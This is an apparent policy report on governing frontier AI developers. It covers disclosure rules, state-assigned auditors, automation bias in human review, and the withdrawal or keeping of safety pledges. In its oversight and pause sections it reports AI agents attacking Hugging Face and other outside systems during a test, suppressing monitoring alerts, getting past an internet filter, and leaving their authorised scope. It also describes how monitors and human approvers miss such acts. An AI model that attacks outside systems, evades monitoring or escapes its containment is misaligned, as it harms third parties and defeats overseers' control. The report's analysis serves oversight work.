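David Weil of Boston University and Archon Fung, Mary Graham and Elena Fagotto of Harvard compared eight American disclosure systems in "The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies" (2006). They concluded that for disclosure to work, people have to use the information in everyday decisions about what to buy, where to work or whom to lend to, and the organisations that disclose it have to notice those choices and respond to them in their own everyday decisions.

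The apparent health benefit of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles disappeared when researchers used better data and methods. From 1998 restaurants had to display a letter grade in the window, where customers could see it before deciding whether to go in. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that grading cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. But Daniel Ho of Stanford and his co-authors (2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Researchers misjudged a policy that affected thousands of restaurants, and they are even more likely to misjudge one that affects a handful of AI developers.

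Hospital report cards show how disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) compared changes among elderly patients admitted with heart attacks in those states with changes elsewhere. They included patients who didn't have surgery, so a hospital couldn't improve the result by refusing to operate on risky patients. Hospitals started choosing healthier patients for surgery. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients.

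Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20 per cent die. The overall death rate is 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the 10 sick patients, the rate drops to 2 per cent even though the surgery is no better. New York adjusted its figures for patients' health, but doctors could still see risks that the adjustment missed.

AI developers could manipulate incident counts in a similar way. Suppose one company's agents escape control 100 times and its monitors catch 80 per cent of the escapes, while another's escape 200 times and its monitors catch 10 per cent. The first company would report 80 incidents and the second 20, so the second would look four times as safe even though its agents escaped twice as often. If regulators or journalists punish high numbers, the easiest way for a company to lower its count is to monitor its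 agents less. Companies could make incident counts less misleading by publishing them alongside results from the planted-sabotage tests described earlier.

Toxic pollution is a closer parallel in one respect, because a factory's neighbours, like the victims of an AI system's cyberattack, may never have bought anything from the company responsible. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by more than 40 per cent in about a decade. It is hard to say how much disclosure contributed, because pollution laws also became stricter and no comparable group of factories was exempt from reporting.

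The reports weren't always accurate either. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton of Duke University (2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the companies' figures also followed suspicious patterns.

### Which conditions hold for AI

These studies suggest that disclosure is more likely to reduce harm when someone can act on the information, companies can't easily manipulate the measure, an independent party checks it, and companies face serious consequences for lying. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

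| Condition | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Someone can act on the information | **Partly.** Customers can choose another company and investors can sell their shares, but outsiders harmed by an internal model have neither option. California can sue. |
| Measures are comparable | **Mostly not.** Each developer decides how to count AI's share of research, and SB 53 doesn't set standard indicators for it. |
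| Someone independent checks | **Rarely.** METR has reviewed Anthropic in depth, but California doesn't require developers to have an audit. |
| False statements are costly | **Partly.** SB 53's fines are small for a large developer, though lawsuits over misleading statements could cost much more. |

Comparable measures may take the longest to develop. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Under the proposal, the federal AI centre would develop these evaluations later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The institute also notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but that four years later the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled.

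Customers might not care that a company supervises its research agents poorly as long as its chatbot works well, since the danger falls mostly on other people. Employees and investors have more reason to respond, but employees need protection when they speak out, and investors may welcome automated research because it could speed up progress. The effect of public disclosure about internal models therefore depends heavily on whether governments act on the information.

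### Reporting to a regulator

Regulators might be able to use this information even if the public can't use most of it. They can hire experts, keep trade secrets confidential, and put a high incident count in context, which would make developers less tempted to hide incidents.

There is good experimental evidence that private reporting can reduce harm under the right conditions. In Gujarat, India, polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements.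 Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The auditors' reports mattered because the regulator already had the power to close factories that broke the rules. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services stop a developer's training run, whatever the office learns from the confidential summaries. The shutdown power in the November recommendations would fill that gap only in emergencies.

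A regulator also needs a clear right to the records. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The two sides would have had less to dispute if the law had listed in advance which incident records developers must hand over.

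When reporting is confidential, a regulator can ignore a warning without anyone finding out. A partial remedy is to keep the data secret but let the auditor publish its conclusion, including whether it disagrees with the company, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

California has begun to regulate the auditors who check AI companies' compliance with state law. Under two laws that Newsom signed in September, these auditors will have to register by 2029, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work or have financial ties that would compromise their judgement. But audits are voluntary and can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat trial suggests that, if California makes audits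 compulsory, it could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund to which all the large developers contribute.

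## Whether people can supervise work done faster than they can review it

Even an auditor assigned and paid by the state sees only a sample of a developer's work. The developer's staff must supervise the rest, and AI agents now produce much of it faster than people can read it.

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. To do that, a supervisor has to see the work, understand it, have time to judge it and have the power to stop it. An engineer with the authority to halt a training run can't use it on a fault she never sees, or on one that takes her a week to understand when the run ends tomorrow. Approval rules mostly give people the power to stop the work, but it is harder to ensure that they see and understand it in time.

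### What oversight policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021, University of Michigan) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world, covering tools such as the risk scores that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions. Fourteen emphasize that officials are free to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

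An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click a button. Green's more serious objection is that even real freedom to overrule an algorithm helps little, because people are bad at telling its good advice from its bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were among the exceptions and overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

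Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers blame junior staff when an algorithm fails. He would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

Software may be easier to supervise than bail decisions, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. But much of AI research is more like the bail decision. A researcher who accepts an agent's choice of training data rarely learns how the model would have turned out with different data.

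### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow a machine's incorrect advice and to miss problems it didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest measurement of people following bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product was simulated and the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the figures don't carry over directly to a clinic.

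Chatbots' errors can also mislead people trained to use them. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

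This trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than they had been without any. The review also reports that people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to check. That is a bad sign for AI research, where checking a result may mean repeating an expensive experiment.

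### Whether a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

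| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

The average result holds for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at experiments with generative AI and found that people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But individual trials point the same way. In a 2024 trial, 50 generalists and emergency doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who used a language model scored 76 per cent and the others scored 74 per cent, according to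 *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

If AI becomes better than people at research, these findings imply that a human approver will often lower the average accuracy of decisions. That isn't enough reason to remove the approver, because average accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The approver catches 5 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 15 good ones, so total mistakes rise from 10 to 20. If wrongly blocking a change delays work by an hour and a harmful change could corrupt the next model, the approver is still well worth having.

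The experiments also provide little evidence about deception. In more than 95 per cent of the earlier set, a person made the final decision after seeing the output of an algorithm that had no incentive to mislead. A model that hid a fault would presumably be harder to supervise.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can read and comment on before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

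Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The company also had more people submitting code, so total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

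The percentages understate the increase in code that no person reviews. For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, 11 had no human review. It now produces about 310, and roughly 99 of them have none, a ninefold increase. Reviewers were still doing the work, but there was far more than they could review. They commented on about 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the original 100, and AI-written changes drew 9 per cent more human comments than similar changes by the same author.

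Despite this, the company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because someone would probably have noticed if a third of the code had gone in unread and much of it had been badly broken.

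Flat revert rates are much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Somebody has to find a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were looking. Faults that make code harder to maintain can take years to cause trouble. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. Customers complain when a product that businesses use every day breaks, but nobody complains when a bug in a safety test lets a flawed model pass. An AI developer could therefore have a low revert rate despite a serious problem.

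This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. But independent researcher Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that these projects produced more code with fewer human review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

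Staff at frontier developers describe the same change. Bodkin and his co-authors quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who placed Anthropic at a stage where people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems to need them.

People who stop reading code may also get worse at it. Bodkin and his co-authors cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

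Programmers gave up reading machine code decades ago. They write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their instructions for the computer. Chan and colleagues point out that this let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. A defender of automation could compare this to handing work to AI, and the comparison is fair for routine code with good tests. It is weaker for a research agent, which has to interpret a loose request instead of following fixed rules as a compiler does. A huge number of users would notice if a compiler went wrong, but the agent's developer may be the only one in a position to notice a bad interpretation.

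### How often people refuse an agent

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an approval rate of 93 per cent in *the human in the loop illusion*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a rate of 97 per cent by August 2026.

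A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfect supervisor would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, someone has to include dangerous requests on purpose and count how many people reject.

Anthropic compared human testers with an automated classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, according to the website Hyrax. The testers stopped 143, or 13.6 per cent. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse over time. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams.

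Anthropic ran this test on its own product and benefits commercially when agents work without interruptions. It reports that users of the automated mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that the classifier could be considerably worse than reported and still outperform a tired person.

Keeping the person as a second check might add little. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent would stop about 6 of those, and a fresh reviewer, who catches 17 per cent, would stop about 20. These figures assume that people are no better or worse at spotting the commands the classifier misses than other dangerous commands. They would catch more if the missed commands looked suspicious to a human.

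The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task. People evidently do read a request when it is infrequent and they care about the answer. Part of the difference is that users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as taste or cost.

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps. They let the agent run longer and interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the rise in interventions as modest. This is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as the person watching can see the trouble.

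### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test in an environment that was supposed to contain them. To pass, they coordinated and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to the National Law Review, no agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI didn't detect the activity until one of the targets had begun tracking the attack.

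The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack, but it didn't know then that it needed to.

To catch the attack while it was happening, OpenAI needed software that could pick out the few messages that a person should review. Having more staff read the agents' output would not have solved the problem. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly 600 hours to read them, or about 15 working weeks.

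OpenAI then temporarily shut down the affected training service and later paused some of its training. Of its November promises, training models without internet access would have addressed the July problem more directly than the 35-second stop. The stop would have made little difference because the order to stop came a week late. Detection may still be the weak point, since OpenAI says its agents have been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Developers also report that their newest models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what the models are doing.

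### Using AI to review AI

If people can't read everything, AI systems can do the first reading and direct people to what matters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers surveyed had already used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it. Most also said they check whether AI comments are valid, though they may overestimate how often.

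*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the best evidence that AI can improve human judgement. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of its answers. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on the average rating from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

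So a warning light can get people to look harder in the right place. We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure, because the same doctors got both. More importantly, the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The other three models weren't especially likely to make the same mistakes, so they were well placed to spot them. When an AI system makes a mistake on its own, a reviewing model with similar training may be prone to the same mistake and miss it.

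Suppose AI agents make 1,000 errors and an AI reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, 100 get through. If 200 of them come from a blind spot the reviewer shares with the agents, it catches 720 of the other 800 and 280 get through. Adding a second copy of the reviewer would still let 208 through, even if the two copies' misses outside the blind spot were independent, and no number of copies could bring the total below 200. A third copy would catch about 7 more errors, while a person who could spot a quarter of the shared ones would catch 50.

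Using an AI reviewer from another developer should help, but nobody knows by how much. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their AI agents' work, but caution that such models may still make similar errors. Many developers train on overlapping text from the internet, and some train on the output of each other's models. A reviewer might also share the aims of the model it reviews, and could then detect a fault without reporting it.

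AI review therefore seems good enough to use on everything, but not yet as the only check on changes that could affect a successor's training or safety tests. People are most useful for catching the errors that AI reviewers are likely to share.

### When human approval has worked

None of these experiments tested people who approve AI research at a frontier developer. In the settings studied, people did better under a few conditions that a developer could reproduce.

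The approver knew the task better than the machine did, as with the bird photographs. This suggests asking people about the parts of AI research they still judge better than AI does, such as whether an experiment is worth running and what its result means. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. In most of the older experiments, the person and the machine had each made the whole decision.

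People were also less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For example, a safety researcher could write down whether raw test results justify the next training run before reading the AI system's view. This takes longer, so a developer could do it for a handful of decisions a week but not for thousands of code changes. An AI's explanation reduces over-reliance only when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, the explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

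Accountability helps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and his co-authors cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield build on this by proposing comprehension audits. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the team responsible for it, as examiners do at a thesis defence. The team would have to explain the work's design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, any work that depended on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

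Random audits of this kind are good at detecting a general decline in understanding. If nobody understood 10 per cent of contributions, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The same audit would be poor at finding a single act of sabotage. If one contribution in 1,000 were bad, the auditor would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it, and so would have to choose the most consequential work instead of sampling at random.

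The number of requests matters as much as who reviews them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they went on, while its users rejected plans fairly often. A developer could follow Green's advice and test human approval before relying on it, by planting faults in the work its staff review and recording how many they catch at different workloads. It would then know roughly how many requests each person can handle in a day, and could limit its agents' requests accordingly or have an automated check handle the routine ones.

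## Whether principles and promises hold when they become costly

If a developer tests its reviewers and finds that they miss too many planted faults, it has to either slow its agents down, which costs money, or accept the risk. Supporters of setting principles in advance hope that companies will settle such choices before money is at stake. The evidence on whether this works comes from research on codes of ethics, scores for companies' earlier promises, and several expensive decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026.

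### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many resembled those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

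Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to each patient, while AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has old and detailed norms, which the profession has revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and medical boards use general principles to rule on particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working.

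AI has since moved slightly closer to medicine in how it enforces commitments, because California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But an engineer who lets an agent start an unapproved training run has no licence to lose. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the people who develop high-risk systems, which would give them a personal reason to refuse to allow such runs.

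*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for people who work in computing. The researchers, at North Carolina State University, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and gave them 11 dilemmas. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw the ACM's code. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma.

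One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 (43 per cent) said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38 per cent) who didn't see it.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With groups of that size, the two rates would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to reach significance on that dilemma. The answers were also hypothetical, and nobody faced a penalty for breaking the code. Studies in other fields have produced mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain why the results vary. It found that simply having a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect when organisations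 made them part of their culture and enforced them.

Knowing about a real scandal was associated with a larger difference in the students' answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more careful for other reasons, but a developer could cheaply test whether teaching staff about the Hugging Face attack works better than giving them a list of principles.

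### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions about the commitments, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

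Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise matters for self-improving AI because someone who stole a model's weights could use the model for automated research without any of the developer's safeguards.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. Strong security is expensive, but companies also have good reasons to keep its details secret, so a low security score could mean either that a company saved money or that it didn't disclose its measures. Some signatories develop few models of their own, and Apple had only five months to produce evidence.

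High scores are just as hard to interpret, because a company might have done the same thing without a promise. OpenAI, for example, might have hired outsiders to look for flaws in its models by attacking them anyway. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to keep each promise, and say which of those things they would not have done without it.

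### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was a harder test, because keeping it could have stopped the company's main business. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, before it had forced the company to pause training or deployment.

The main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Anthropic also thought the pledge had design flaws.

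Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy was widely understood to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company so much that the effect would be similar.

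Anthropic had also expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. The evidence on biological weapons was less clear. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results of a large laboratory trial were too ambiguous to show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Pausing on evidence like this might not have persuaded anyone.

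The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that it had crossed a threshold, as GovAI points out.

The change came during a dispute with the Pentagon that threatened a $200 million contract. An unnamed source said the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people rely on a promise it intended to keep only in some circumstances. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people chose careers because of it. A third argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others point out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a lot of money if the company kept going. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible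 Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specific accounts of who promised what. The policy had contained an escape clause from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. A careful reader could have found the clause in a footnote, but GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

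The critics have the stronger argument about protection. The pledge was supposed to constrain Anthropic when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it when that began to look likely. The company may have been right that stopping alone would do little good, but outsiders who depended on the pledge had no say in the decision to withdraw it.

The same policy did change Anthropic's behaviour when compliance was easier. Karnofsky believes that without a policy like it, the company's models would have been less resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Filters against such requests needed work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave those teams a common goal. This is the judgement of someone who worked on the policy, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Still, the written promise plausibly made the company do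 something it would otherwise have neglected.

### Why companies paused in 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, it and OpenAI both paused some training. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' responses.

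Incidents are the most likely cause of these pauses. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations. OpenAI's written framework also contributed, because the company had evidence by early August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. But the framework was already in force before the attack and hadn't prevented the conditions that made the attack possible.

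OpenAI stopped some of its work again in September, after one of its agents got past an internet filter during training on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so on either account OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done.

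A week later, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence that safety testing can affect a business decision, because the problem appeared in a test and stopping the release had an obvious commercial cost. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have done the same under less pressure, since the company had just had a series of embarrassing incidents and California was investigating it.

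OpenAI's competitors didn't wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the filter incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. So a leading developer can hold a model back while rivals release theirs, at least for a while. But OpenAI had begun releasing the original GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. A company that had fallen behind might have decided differently.

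In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training for its next frontier model. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that more than 100 additional employees moved to safety and security work. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

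If leading American developers are three months apart, a six-week delay is half of a typical lead. Anthropic could lose less than that, because during the delay it can keep selling its existing models and improve the data and methods for the postponed run. OpenAI found in August that restricting one project doesn't necessarily slow a company's work by the same amount, when other models took up most of the computing power that Astra no longer used.

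No law required the delay, and Amodei says no security incident prompted it. He says Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. The company had also just declared that it had reached its threshold for accelerated AI research, but its scaling policy mainly calls for more security, monitoring and disclosure at that point. Public pressure may have contributed, since METR had published its findings on the company's acceleration earlier that month. The available evidence isn't enough to separate these influences.

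In February Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and in November it chose to delay anyway. A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic set the new standard itself, so it can decide when it has met it. Amodei says the company would stop altogether if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but nobody outside Anthropic can invoke that promise.

None of these decisions shows how a company would behave if stopping meant losing its competitive position for years. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and most followed visible failures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development alone unless regulators act. Their claim may overstate the difficulty of a short pause, but it is more convincing for a long one.

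### The White House Accord

The US government responded with a new set of voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page and quotes the president's term for the approach, "self-policing".

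In December, officials met the companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table lists those dates alongside the Accord's four layers of control.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to in September | What they agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
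| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It calls for every signatory to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and its December deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has missed one. It also makes a board committee responsible for acting on the auditor's findings, which addresses one of the weaknesses of disclosure.

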